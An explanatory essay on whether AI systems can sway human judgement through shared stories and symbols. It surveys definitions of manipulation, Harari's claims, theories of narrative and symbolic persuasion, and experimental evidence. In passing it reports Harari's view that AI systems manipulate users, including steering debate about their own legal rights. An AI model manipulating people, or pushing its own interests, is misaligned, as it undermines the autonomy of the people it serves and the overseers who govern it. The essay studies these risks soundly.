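# How AI systems can sway human judgement through shared stories and symbols

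## What counts as manipulation through shared stories and symbols

People judge many public questions partly through stories and symbols they share with others, such as a founding myth, a flag, a scene from scripture or a popular film. Politicians, preachers and advertisers have long drawn on them. AI systems can now write stories and draw pictures on request, and some writers, most prominently the historian Yuval Noah Harari, think this gives machines a new power over human judgement. Testing that idea requires a clear definition of "manipulation", because the term has several competing definitions and a message can move people without manipulating them.

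Suppose a British government wants to raise income tax by a penny in the pound to pay for carers who visit old people at home. It prints three leaflets. The first has a table showing what the rise would cost households at five levels of income, how much it would bring in, and how many more people would get a carer. The second tells the story of the Harrises, a family in Leeds. Mr Harris has dementia, his daughter has given up her job to look after him, and with a carer four mornings a week she could go back to work. The third has only a slogan, "A penny for the country that raised you", under a large Union Jack.

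The Harris leaflet is a narrative, an account that links events, characters and causes to explain what happened and why. A shared narrative is one that most members of a group know and know that the others know. The Harris story is not shared, because nobody has heard of the Harrises before. For British readers, the home front of the Second World War is a shared narrative, with its rationing, air raids and everybody doing their bit. The flag is a symbol, which is an image, object, word or gesture that stands for something larger to the members of a group. A cultural cue is any detail, however small, that calls up a shared narrative, a symbol or a group identity. A drawing of a wartime ration book on the Harrises' kitchen table will make many British readers think of 1940, even though the text never mentions the war.

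### Where persuasion turns into manipulation

All three leaflets are persuasion in the broad sense, because they use communication to try to change what someone believes, feels or does. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of giving them something to assess. Philosophers disagree about how to recognise it.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by finding and exploiting weak points in how that person decides. An influence is covert, in their sense, if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. This distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which they limit to giving reasons, and from coercion. Both are open by comparison;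 a threat works only if the victim notices it.

This fits the ration book rather well, since few readers would realise that it had made them more favourable to the tax. It fits the flag badly, because the flag fills half the page. Even if readers don't notice the flag's effect on them, a reader who wondered whether it was swaying them could probably find out, and then the influence would no longer count as hidden.

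In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) thinks it is a mistake to require that manipulation be concealed. His counterexample is the guilt trip, where the victim may see exactly what is happening and still give in. He also explains why so many philosophers have wanted the requirement. Without it, open manipulation seems hard to treat as a distinct category, because if the victim goes along willingly, it is hard to say what was wrong, and if the victim does not, the case looks like coercion. Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. On a natural reading, that shifts attention from the reader to the designer. A campaign team that chose the flag because it tested well, and never considered whether a flag gives anybody a reason to want home care, was careless even if it displayed the flag openly.

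A third account deals with AI directly. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) divide persuasion into two kinds, rational and manipulative. An AI system's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to have the same effect by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of the decision. Deception is one form of manipulation, but much manipulation involves no false belief. They also borrow a distinction from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby between manipulation that bypasses reason by working below awareness and manipulation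 that counters reason by stirring a feeling that the person notices but that pulls against their considered judgement. The ration book might be an example of the first kind and a guilt trip an example of the second.

Under these definitions, a table in one of the leaflets could be manipulative, just as a story could, even if every figure in it were true. It might quote the tax per day and the benefits per decade, or leave out the income band that loses most. El-Sayed and colleagues list both tricks, as reference-point framing and cherry-picking respectively.

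The Harris story informs a reader if families like this are common, the tax would pay for four mornings of care, and daughters in this position do go back to work. Someone who read only the table might never have thought about the jobs people give up to nurse their parents. The story's sadness does not disqualify it. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that emotion can belong in sound deliberation. They add that an argument in terms the audience cannot follow is not rational persuasion, so the story may be the more honest form for someone who cannot read a table of tax incidence. The story starts to bypass reasoning when the Harrises are one family in ten thousand and its vividness leads the reader to take them for typical.

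The flag is the hardest of the three to defend because it gives readers no information about carers or costs. A patriot might object that it reminds her of something she cares about, and that reminding people of their own values is no trick. But whether this tax serves the country is in dispute, and the flag leads readers to assume that it does by association. If the leaflet had argued the connection, the flag would only decorate that argument. None of this depends on whether the tax is a good idea. El-Sayed and colleagues separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome, and even an honest table could persuade a country to adopt a bad tax.

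They admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence on exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Their list of persuasive mechanisms includes flattery, personalisation, false authority and scapegoating, but not stories or symbols. The nearest entries are pressure to conform to a group and the treatment of outsiders as alien. They call the list a starting point and limit it mostly to text, so the omission doesn't show whether they think stories and symbols matter.

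Intent is harder to judge when an AI system writes the leaflet. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind a chatbot, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Suppose a charity asks an LLM for a leaflet supporting the tax, and the draft includes the ration book. The charity didn't ask for the ration book, and the company that built the model never thought about rationing. The model may have included it because British appeals to common sacrifice in its training text often mention the war, which would not involve a plan to exploit anybody.

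Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, describe a real case of the same kind. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced through long conversations that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and he said so publicly. Google had not intended this. Burtell and Woodside therefore define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it. El-Sayed and colleagues similarly include "likely to" in their definitions, and a draft European ban that they quote covered the effect of a technique as well as its objective. For an AI system, then, the "attempt" in the definition of persuasion has to include output that is likely to change minds, although this standard leaves open who is to blame.

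### Harari's claim and what one can test in it

In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* (2023), Harari argued that AI had gained the ability to manipulate and generate language, in words, sounds and images, and that this amounted to control of the system on which civilisation runs. On this view, human rights, gods and money exist because people use language to tell stories and write laws and scriptures about them, so whoever commands language can influence all of them.

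He wrote that AI had already gained command of language, but he treated its takeover of culture as a question about the future. He asked what will happen when AI begins to produce stories, laws and religions, and he expected it to imitate human models at first. One of his examples was QAnon, the conspiracy movement whose followers pored over anonymous online messages as if they were scripture. To the best of his knowledge, people had written all of those messages and bots had only helped spread them. A cult with a machine-written holy text was still only a possibility.

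In the same essay, Harari also argued that AI can form close relationships with people and use those relationships to change their opinions. This argument is easily confused with the one about culture, but it doesn't depend on shared stories. A chatbot that brings up a user's late father is drawing on private knowledge, and it could do so even if the user had never heard of any national myth.

Harari has since developed both arguments. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* (2024), an interview about his book *Nexus*, he explained that strangers cooperate in huge numbers because they believe the same stories. He gave the face of Jesus as an example. The Bible doesn't describe it and no known portrait dates from Jesus's lifetime, yet people have made billions of pictures of him over two thousand years, and the pictures look alike everywhere. Evidently people can share a symbol even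 if it isn't a true likeness. Harari also observed that the same story has inspired both hospitals and crusades, which suggests that a symbol doesn't push judgement in one fixed direction.

At Davos in January 2026, Harari predicted that AI will take over anything made of words and will mass-produce thoughts by combining words, symbols and images. The session is transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). The moderator, the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, doubted that people would value the result as much. She pointed out that crowds still watch the Olympics although machines and animals are faster, and she expected to value a book by Harari above one by an AI. He replied that people never defined themselves by running, whereas they do define themselves by thinking. That may be right about identity, but it does not answer her doubt as it applies to persuasion,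 because if readers care who is telling the story, a machine could write as well as a person and still sway them less.

In August 2026 Yuval Noah Harari again pointed to what AI systems know about individual users. According to Infobae's *Yuval Noah Harari advirtió que la IA será cada vez más capaz* (2026), he told *The Economist* that AI systems will orchestrate and manipulate the debate about their own legal rights, and that this was already happening. The reasons he gave were that they know a user's personal history and sore points, talk with that user for hours a day, and have mastered language. Of these advantages, only the mastery of language has much to do with shared culture.

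Harari argues from history and analogy, and he offers no measurements. No experiment could confirm or refute the whole of what he says. It does, however, contain three narrower claims that researchers can test:

1. Shared culture moves judgement: people judge a proposal differently because of a shared narrative or symbol, with the facts held constant.
2. AI systems can produce the cues that have this effect, or select them from what already exists.
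3. AI systems do this more strongly, or for more people, than human persuaders do.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If the first two hold and the third fails, AI is just another source of persuasive writing, though perhaps a cheap one. An AI system might also out-argue people by piling up facts, and that real advantage would not support Harari's view of culture. The "or" in the third claim matters because a leaflet that slightly sways a million readers can shift more opinion in total than a brilliant one that reaches ten thousand.

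### How researchers measure an effect

Researchers usually measure persuasion with an experiment that includes a control group, meaning people who receive no message or a message about something else. For example, a computer might assign 2,000 volunteers at random to four groups of 500. Three groups each read a different leaflet, and the control group reads about gardening. Everybody then rates the tax rise from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour). The persuasive effect of a leaflet is the difference between its readers' average rating and the control group's. If the control group averages 50, the readers of the table 54, the readers of the Harris story 57 and the readers of the flag leaflet 53, the effects are 4, 7 and 3 points. Because the groups were assigned at random, they should otherwise be much alike, so if the differences are larger than chance would readily produce,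 the leaflets are the likely cause.

An average effect of 7 percentage points could mean that every reader moved by 7 points, or that one in ten moved by 70 and the rest not at all. It doesn't show that seven readers in a hundred changed sides.

These invented figures would not show the flag's effect, either, because the flag leaflet, unlike the others, has a slogan and no table. To isolate the symbol, a researcher would print the table twice, once with the flag and once with a plain coloured banner of the same size, and compare the two. To test the third claim, a researcher would compare readers of an AI's leaflet with readers of one by a capable human campaigner, and the result would depend heavily on how capable that campaigner was.

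What the researcher measured also matters. A study may record whether people paid attention, how absorbed they were in a story (psychologists call this transportation), what they thought afterwards, or what they did. Burtell and Woodside cite an older distinction that the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues drew between opinions, a person's usual answers to a specific question, and attitudes, the inclination to approach or avoid something. By this definition, a rating from 0 to 100 is an opinion. The volunteer whose rating moved 7 points on Monday may have returned to the original rating by Friday, or may keep the new opinion and never act on it.

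The size of an effect also doesn't show whether readers were manipulated. The Harris story could have produced its 7-point effect by teaching people something about unpaid care or by making them think such families are more common than they are. To help tell these apart, researchers can ask readers afterwards how many such families they think there are and compare the guesses with the true number. For the flag, they could warn half the readers beforehand that the designers had put it there to win them over. If the effect disappeared among those readers, that would be some evidence that it had depended on readers not noticing the attempt to influence them, although people also resist simply because they dislike such attempts.

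## Theories of how shared stories and symbols change a judgement

If the story of the Harris family moved its readers by 7 points and the table of costs moved its readers by 4, several theories could explain the difference. Psychologists have studied how a story affects a reader's attention. Economists have asked how well it explains facts the reader already knows. Political scientists have focused more on symbols, and on how they affect a crowd or people's sense of which side they are on. These explanations could all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions, and only some of them require the story or symbol to be shared.

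### Absorption and missing objections

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe transportation as a state in which attention, mental imagery and feeling all focus on the events of a story. They took the metaphor from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses touch with part of it, and comes back somewhat changed.

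According to the theory, a reader of the Harris leaflet pictures the kitchen, feels for the daughter and wants to know whether she will get her job back. While absorbed in the story, the reader finds it harder to recall facts from outside it, for example that her own council already pays for some carers. She would need such facts to raise objections, so she does less of what psychologists call counterarguing, which is forming objections while taking in a message. Green and Brock draw on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's suggestion that people believe what they read by default and that disbelief takes extra effort. An absorbed reader is less willing or less able to make that effort.

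The same theory includes two other ways a story can persuade, both of which can work even if the reader has objections. A vivid story may feel like first-hand experience, which strongly shapes attitudes. A reader who grows fond of the daughter may also give her opinions more weight.

Green and Brock measure absorption, which they call transportation, with 15 statements, each rated on a seven-point scale, so scores range from 15 to 105. Some statements are about picturing the events or being moved by them. Others, which are scored in reverse, are about letting one's mind wander or noticing activity in the room. If the theory is right, readers with higher scores should agree more with whatever the story implies, interrupting their absorption should weaken the effect, and labelling the story as fiction should make little difference. Their experiments broadly supported these predictions. They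 were more cautious about whether absorbed readers object less, writing only that transportation "may reduce negative cognitive responding". Green and Appel (2024) still list reduced resistance as one of the processes that may result from transportation. An experiment can show that absorbed readers agree more without showing that they objected less, since they may have agreed because they liked a character.

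Green and Brock expect a story's power to absorb readers to depend on more than the writer's skill. They think some people are absorbed more easily than others, and that circumstances also matter. If so, a machine that wrote better stories than any campaigner would still fail to absorb many readers, for example because noise distracted them.

The theory does not require a narrative to be shared. Green and Brock call their narratives "public" because many people could come across them, and readers can worry about the Harrises without having heard of them before. The theory also explains little about symbols. Transportation needs a plot with an open question or a conflict to resolve. A flag has no plot, so at most it might remind people of a story that once absorbed them.

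### Stories as explanations of known facts

A different theory assumes that listeners pay attention and reason about the evidence. In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019), the persuader adds no facts. Both persuader and listener already know the facts, and the persuader offers an interpretation of them, which the paper calls a model. The listener compares this interpretation with the one she already had and adopts whichever makes the known facts more probable. The word "story" also fits, provided the story includes some account of what caused what.

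Suppose that a factory in a small town has had three good years followed by three bad ones, and that everybody in the town knows it. On the steady story, the factory has a fixed chance θ of a good year. Nobody knows θ, and every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely beforehand (a "uniform prior"). For any given θ, the probability of three good years and then three bad ones is θ³(1 − θ)³. The average over all values of θ is

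∫₀¹ θ³(1 − θ)³ dθ = 1/140.

With a uniform prior, the forecast for the next year is the number of good years plus one, divided by the number of years plus two. That gives 4/8, or 1/2.

Now somebody in the pub tells a story of decline. The founder retired after the third year, his son took over, and the factory has been a different business ever since. On this account there are two unknown rates, one for each manager, and the probability of the record is

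∫₀¹ θ³ dθ × ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)³ dθ = 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

In the story of decline, only the son's three bad years count towards the forecast. This story fits the record 8.75 times better than the steady story (140/16), so a listener who follows the rule will adopt it. Her forecast will drop from 50 percent to 20 percent, although she has learned no new fact about the results.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. In one story, her chance of success has stayed the same throughout, and her next company has a 57 percent chance of succeeding. In the other, "this time is different" and only the last three companies count, so the chance is 80 percent. Her record has a probability of 1.7 percent under the first story and 8.3 percent under the second. In their example, the first story is true and the investor is aware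 of it, but she still abandons it for the second, which fits the record better.

Part of this advantage comes from hindsight. The man in the pub could have put the break after any of the first five years, and he chose the best fit. If a cautious listener gave all five places equal weight, the average fit of a story with a break would be 0.0225, only 3.15 times better than the steady story. If she also thought that only one factory in ten goes through such a break in six years, she would keep the steady story. Schwartzstein and Sunderam instead assume that listeners have no prior view about which stories are likely, cannot invent their own, and don't allow for the persuader's freedom to choose a story after seeing the facts.

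Even so, a persuader cannot make these listeners believe just anything. By Bayes' rule, the belief in some state of affairs after hearing a story equals the earlier belief, times the probability of the facts given that state, divided by the fit of the story. No probability exceeds 1, so

new belief ≤ earlier belief / fit.

In another of their examples, an investor thinks that one managed fund in five is good. He sees that a certain fund had high returns last year, which had a probability of 35 percent under his own interpretation. A broker claims that only good funds ever have high returns. Under her story, the probability of high returns is only 20 percent, so he rejects it. To persuade him, she needs a story that raises this probability to 35 percent, and then the highest probability of a good fund that she can convince him of is 0.20/0.35, or 57 percent. That is enough in this example,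 because he invests if the probability is at least 50 percent. But the general trade-off remains, since a story that makes the facts unsurprising gives people little reason to change their minds.

If several persuaders compete to explain the record, the trade-off also pushes them towards stories that fit it so closely that the record hardly changes anyone's beliefs. In a later working paper about social networks, Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people adopt the best-fitting interpretation among those held by the people they know. In many kinds of network, these exchanges leave beliefs closer to where they started than the data alone would have left them.

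Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the rule directly. Volunteers playing investors saw ten years of successes and failures at an imaginary company. They knew that its chief executive had changed once and that the chance of success might have changed then. Other volunteers, playing advisors, sent each investor a message naming the year of the change and the chance of success before and after it. Each advisor earned money by making the investor either optimistic, pessimistic or accurate, and the investor didn't know which.

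Investors shifted their judgements towards the advisor's claims, even when they knew that the advisor had no extra information. They shifted further when the story fitted the record better, and when Barron and Fries worsened the fit, fewer investors believed the story. In one round, investors had to choose between the true process and one an advisor had invented, and 49 percent chose the invented one. Three changes meant to protect investors did not bring the average investor closer to the truth.

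This is good evidence for the rule of fit, although investors sometimes preferred a story that fit slightly worse. It is not evidence about culture, because nobody has memories of a change of chief executive at an imaginary company. Shared narratives could affect which stories a listener is prepared to consider, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam take as given. They also mention a possible extension in which listeners find some stories less plausible than others at first hearing. In a town where people have told each other for forty years how the mills closed, they might consider the story of the founder's son when people elsewhere would not. This would be a sensible way to add culture to the theory, but Barron and Fries did not test it.

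### When two stories fit equally well

In the factory union's story, things also went wrong under the son, but he has just sold the business, and a new manager will make a fresh start on Monday. This story has the same break after year three, so it fits the six known years exactly as well as the story of decline.

| Story about the factory | Probability of the six known years | Chance that next year is good |
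|---|---:|---:|
| One steady rate throughout | 1/140 | 1/2 |
| Break after year two | 1/60 | 1/3 |
| Break after year three | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| Break after year three, and another now | 1/16 | 1/2 |

Fit alone is not enough to choose between the last two. In *A Model of Competing Narratives*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2018) propose that people prefer the combination of story and policy that gives them the most hope for the future, after allowing for how much they dislike the policy itself. They can choose this way because a single voter has almost no influence on policy, so a comforting mistake does her almost no harm.

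Eliaz and Spiegler represent a narrative as a diagram of causes, with arrows running from a policy through other events to an outcome. Their main example concerns sanctions against a hostile regime, in a world where sanctions in fact make no difference to whether the regime falls. In round numbers, a record of 100 years might look like this:

| Policy | Regime | Nationalism in the country | Years |
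|---|---|---|---:|
| Sanctions | Fell | Weak | 25 |
| Sanctions | Survived | Strong | 25 |
| No sanctions | Fell | Weak | 25 |
| No sanctions | Survived | Weak | 25 |

The regime fell in half of the years with sanctions and in half of the years without them. A dove says that sanctions stir up nationalism and that nationalism keeps the regime in power. He can point out that nationalism was strong in half of the years with sanctions and in none of the others. He can add that the regime fell in 50 of the 75 years when nationalism was weak and never when it was strong. Anyone who chains these true figures together will conclude that the regime has a two-in-three chance of falling without sanctions and a one-in-three chance with them.

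A hawk says that nationalism comes and goes by itself, and that sanctions work when it is weak. Nationalism was weak in 75 of 100 years, and the regime fell whenever sanctions coincided with weak nationalism. By his account, the regime has a 75 percent chance of falling with sanctions and a 37.5 percent chance without them.

Every figure in both accounts is accurate. The dove wrongly assumes that sanctions add nothing to the forecast once nationalism is known, and the hawk wrongly assumes that sanctions and nationalism are unrelated. The figures in each account refute the other, but the theory assumes that the public doesn't compare the two. Eliaz and Spiegler add that someone who did notice the conflict might decide that all narratives are wrong and keep the one that makes her feel hopeful.

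The more often a country has used sanctions, the worse the outcome people expect if they believe the hawk's story and the better the outcome they expect if they believe the dove's, so neither side wins for good. In the paper's example, the two stories balance when the hawkish policy is in force about 59 percent of the time. This is one possible explanation of why people who want the same thing and have access to the same record become polarised.

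A theory of hope can accommodate the many successful political stories that are gloomy, because the hope is about the policy. A story of national ruin can be very hopeful if it ends with a cure. The evidence for hopeful choice is thinner than the evidence for fit. *Competing Narratives in Action* (2024) followed the same people through the Covid-19 pandemic and found that they changed their beliefs about whether precautions worked when their sense of the risk changed. A model in which people believe what suits them can explain this pattern, but people may instead have looked harder at the evidence once they were frightened.

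### Symbols that everyone sees everyone else see

Michael Chwe, an American political scientist, studied decisions that depend on what other people will do. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), he argued that public ceremonies and symbols help people act together by creating common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end.

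Suppose a hundred tenants in a block of flats are fed up with the damp. Each would withhold her rent if she expected at least sixty others to do the same, but would otherwise pay for fear of eviction. An organiser puts a letter under every door. All the tenants read it and agree with all of it, but Mrs Khan doesn't know whether her neighbours read theirs. Even if she guesses that they did, she may worry that they are unsure whether she read hers. So she pays, and the other tenants, who have the same doubts, pay too.

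If the organiser instead reads the letter aloud in the courtyard with all the tenants present, each can see the others listening. Their opinion of the damp hasn't changed, but each now has reason to expect the others to join in. An established symbol such as a red flag helps in the same way, because the tenants know what it stands for and know that their neighbours know. A logo that the organiser drew last night would not have this effect, even if everybody liked it.

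On this account, two messages could have the same effect on people's ratings from 0 to 100 but very different effects on what people do. A researcher who surveyed the tenants one by one would miss the difference. Unlike transportation and the rule of fit, this account depends on the story or symbol being shared.

The logic holds if people have the motives Chwe gives them. His accounts of royal processions and other rituals are interpretations of history. He also found that companies selling products that people prefer to buy when others do paid more per viewer to advertise on the most popular television programmes. This fits the theory, since viewers of a popular programme know that many others are watching. But the finding is a correlation, and these companies may differ from other advertisers in other ways.

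The need for common knowledge can limit what AI achieves through private, tailored messages, which are popularly seen as its strength in persuasion. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that a persuader can sometimes win over two different listeners with two private messages when no single public message would work on both. An LLM that talked to each tenant alone could likewise tell each a different story. But a tenant persuaded in a private chat learns nothing about her neighbours unless the chatbot tells her that they agree and she trusts it. A picture that all the tenants on a block have seen, and know the others have seen, might therefore do more for a rent strike than many persuasive private conversations.

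### Symbols that tell people which side they are on

The American political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that symbols can reassure people and so make them do less. In his view, most people encounter politics as a series of symbols, remote from anything they can check. For example, a government may pass a strict law against monopolies and then hardly enforce it. The law's existence reassures the public, which stops paying attention, while the companies concerned go on bargaining with officials over the details that affect their profits. Edelman based his argument on cases and did not measure how reassured the public was.

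David Sears, an American political psychologist, developed a version of symbolic politics that researchers could test with surveys. In his account, people form lasting feelings about parties, nations and social groups, mostly when young. A symbol in a political message later evokes one of these feelings, and people transfer it to the policy without much calculating what they stand to gain or lose. A reader of the flag leaflet would therefore judge the tax for home care mainly by how she feels about the flag, even if her own father needed a carer.

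Sears, Richard Lau, Tom Tyler and Harris Allen compared the two kinds of motive in a 1980 article, using a national survey from the 1976 American presidential election that covered opinions on jobs, health insurance, crime, and the busing of children to desegregate schools. Party loyalty, ideology and racial prejudice correlated with these opinions far more strongly than personal stake did. But these attitudes were not randomly assigned, so the survey cannot show that they caused the opinions. Questions about racial prejudice also resemble questions about busing, and part of the strong link may come from that overlap. The survey measured the feelings that symbols are supposed to evoke without showing anyone a symbol, so the link between the symbols and the feelings was inferred.

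The theory implies that an average can hide a symbol's effect. If a flag raises support for the tax by 6 points among half the readers and lowers it by 6 among the other half, the average effect is zero. Results that reported only this average would make the campaign look harmless, although it had pushed the two halves 12 points further apart.

Group identity and causal stories can also work together. *False Narratives and Political Mobilization* (Eliaz, Galperti and Spiegler, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a political platform has three parts: a policy, a coalition of social groups, and a narrative that attributes something everyone values to a cause that may be spurious. The narrative gives the coalition's members a shared belief. How far they mobilise depends on the strength of that belief and on their existing attitudes to the policy. In the model, false stories can therefore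 move a group's members to act as well as change their opinions.

### AI as an instrument and a participant

*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) offers a theory made with AI in mind, unlike those above. It starts with embeddings, the long lists of numbers that an AI system can use to represent words or pictures. Things used in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers can treat the lists as positions in a space and measure how close two ideas lie in the writing of a given group or period. For example, golf lies nearer to wealth and boxing nearer to poverty. A nation would be a region containing its flag, anthem, monuments and constitution.

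Some predictions from this method have been good. Guilbeault and colleagues describe work by Austin Kozlowski, Hyunku Kwon and Evans, who used GPT-3, an LLM trained on pre-pandemic text, to predict the attitudes and arguments that Republicans and Democrats would later express about vaccine mandates. The model had evidently learned enough about how each party thinks to predict its response to a new issue.

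Guilbeault and colleagues call AI used this way a mirror of culture. The same AI is also an engine of cultural change, because a system that can predict how Republicans will talk about vaccines can write a message for Republicans about vaccines. From this, Guilbeault and colleagues derive what they playfully call an uncertainty principle, after Heisenberg's. The more precisely AI systems measure a culture's current state, the worse they predict how it will change, because people use the same systems to change it. In one of their examples, a pollster discovers a new cluster of voters, and campaigns then write messages for that cluster. The messages change what its members think, so the pollster's findings go out of date.

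The pollster example is convincing within its limits and doesn't depend on AI, but it doesn't show whether forecasts of culture have actually become worse. For that claim, Guilbeault and colleagues cite, among other works, a study by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, which found that AI models trained repeatedly on AI-made text lose fidelity to the original data. The study doesn't compare earlier and later forecasts of a culture. However, Guilbeault and colleagues also report evidence that AI makes writing and research more uniform, and a more uniform culture should be easier to predict.

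Their discussion of "cultural familiarity" is the part of their argument that bears most directly on manipulation. A human persuader has to work from close knowledge of a few cultures, while an AI system can draw on the records of very many and look for the approach that suits each audience. They regard this as different in kind from older propaganda, and they hold that the model best at predicting a person's beliefs is best placed to change them. That last claim needs more support than they give it, since a good pollster may be a hopeless campaigner. They cite experiments in which politically biased AI shifted opinions, but a biased system could do that with ordinary arguments. A test of their claim would vary the familiar cultural material while holding the argument fixed.

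They acknowledge that current LLMs have limits. LLMs learn from large amounts of text and tend towards the typical, so they capture entrenched identities, such as American partisanship, better than weaker ones, such as being a birdwatcher. LLMs also have trouble reproducing the differences between individuals, though careful prompting helps. If this is right, an LLM should be better at using the Union Jack than the symbols that unite a particular village. That would be enough for mass persuasion, but it counts against the idea that an LLM can find the private symbol that moves each person.

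Guilbeault and colleagues also point to a measured effect that can occur without anyone trying to persuade. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2025) found that small errors in perceptual, emotional and social judgements grew as people interacted repeatedly with AI systems, and that the people did not realise how much the AI had contributed. Guilbeault and colleagues extend this result to a slow drift of whole cultures, which is plausible but extrapolates from experiments on individuals.

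Scholars disagree about whether to think of AI as an actor. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in 2025 that large AI models are best seen as a cultural and social technology, closer to the printing press, the market or a bureaucracy than to an intelligent agent. Guilbeault and colleagues, who include Evans, summarise this view as saying that such models reorganise what people have made and return it with some loss. The dispute is about classification, so no experiment will settle it, but it affects who should be scrutinised. Harari writes of AI as a new teller of stories. If it is more like a press, then the people who own it, instruct it and choose what to print deserve much of the attention that he directs at the machine.

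Levin Brinkmann and colleagues (2023) take a middle position in *Machine Culture*. On a standard evolutionary view, culture changes because people create new things, pass them on, and keep only some of them. As Guilbeault and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that AI now plays a part in all three processes. AI produces new strategies and images, chatbots pass on what they have learned from human text, and recommender systems affect whom and what people learn from.

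The favourite example is the now-famous Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 game of Go. AlphaGo had estimated a one-in-10,000 chance that a human would play it. Guilbeault and colleagues cite later research finding that human play became more novel and better after such programs appeared. So people do adopt cultural novelties from machines. But Go players can tell that a move is good because it wins games, while a new myth or emblem has no such measure. Its success depends on whether people believe it, and often on whether they expect others to believe it.

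## Laboratory experiments with stories, metaphors and symbols made by people

Researchers have tested most of these devices with material that people wrote or chose, and the results are mixed. The effects of stories have held up fairly well, but those of brief glimpses of a flag have not. These results matter for AI because if a flag in the corner of a page changes nobody's mind when a campaigner puts it there, it probably won't when an AI system does.

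Experimenters use different scales, so they often express effects in standard deviations to compare results. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If ratings of the home-care tax have a standard deviation of 25 points, a leaflet that raises the average rating by 5 points has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, though a campaigner would consider 0.2 a good result for a leaflet.

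### Absorbing stories

Green and Brock ran four experiments, each with between 69 and 274 American undergraduates. In three of them, the students read "Murder at the Mall", a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. They then answered questions about how common such killings are, how much freedom psychiatric patients should have, and whether the world is just. The story took no explicit position on any of these questions.

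More absorbed readers tended to answer more in line with the story, but not consistently. In the first experiment, only the result for the question about violence was statistically significant, and only barely. In the second, the clearest result was that absorbed readers agreed more that "crime doesn't pay". Green and Brock counted this as a lesson of the story because the killer gained nothing, and they also counted the belief that the world is unjust. Another researcher might have drawn the opposite lesson about crime, and such freedom of interpretation makes it easier to find an effect. When they pooled the three experiments, though, absorbed readers leaned towards the story on all the measures.

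Green and Brock did not control how absorbed these students became, so people who already feared psychiatric patients may simply have found the story more gripping. They checked this with 50 other students, whose beliefs they had recorded weeks earlier, and found that these beliefs did not predict absorption. This is evidence against that explanation, but the sample was small.

They also tried to control absorption directly. They told some students to imagine themselves as Katie's sister, like an actor preparing a part, and others to look for words too hard for a fourth grader. This made little difference. Several students in the second group said they got caught up in the story and couldn't keep to their task.

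The fourth experiment used a tamer story, about a starving boy and his dog on an ice floe who each resist the temptation to eat the other. This time the word-hunt worked. On the absorption scale from 15 to 105, the word-hunters averaged 59 and ordinary readers 64. Their average agreement with statements about loyalty and friendship, on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows:

| Group | Average agreement |
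|---|---:|
| No story, or an unrelated one | 4.50 |
| Story, while hunting for hard words | 4.65 |
| Story, read normally | 4.86 |

The story shifted ordinary readers' beliefs by about 0.6 standard deviations, and the word-hunt reduced that shift by more than half. Of the four experiments, this one provides the best evidence that absorption causes agreement. Its weakness is that the word-hunters also remembered slightly less of the story. The difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant when Green and Brock adjusted for memory-test scores, although it remained significant when they adjusted using the thoughts students had listed.

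Green and Brock found weaker evidence that absorbed readers raise fewer objections. In the second experiment they asked the students to go back over the text and circle any "false notes". The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages each and the less absorbed half more than 10. This fits the theory, but the students circled the passages after they had finished reading, and noticing false notes may itself make a reader less absorbed. The sample of 69 students was too small to test whether raising fewer objections explained the change in beliefs.

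None of these stories was shared in the way a national myth is. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* comes closest to testing familiarity. In that study, 152 students read about a gay man who attends his college fraternity's reunion, and those with relevant experience, such as having gay friends or knowing about fraternities, became more absorbed. But these students were familiar with the subject, and the study did not test the effect of a story that a reader's whole group already knows.

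### What happens when researchers pool the experiments

The result of an experiment with one story may depend on that story. Meta-analyses reduce this problem by combining the results of many experiments. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled experiments that compared people who had received a story with people who had not. They reported correlations of 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes and 0.17 for intentions, equivalent to differences of 0.34 to 0.39 standard deviations if the groups were of equal size. The correlation for behaviour was 0.23, but it came from only five comparisons.

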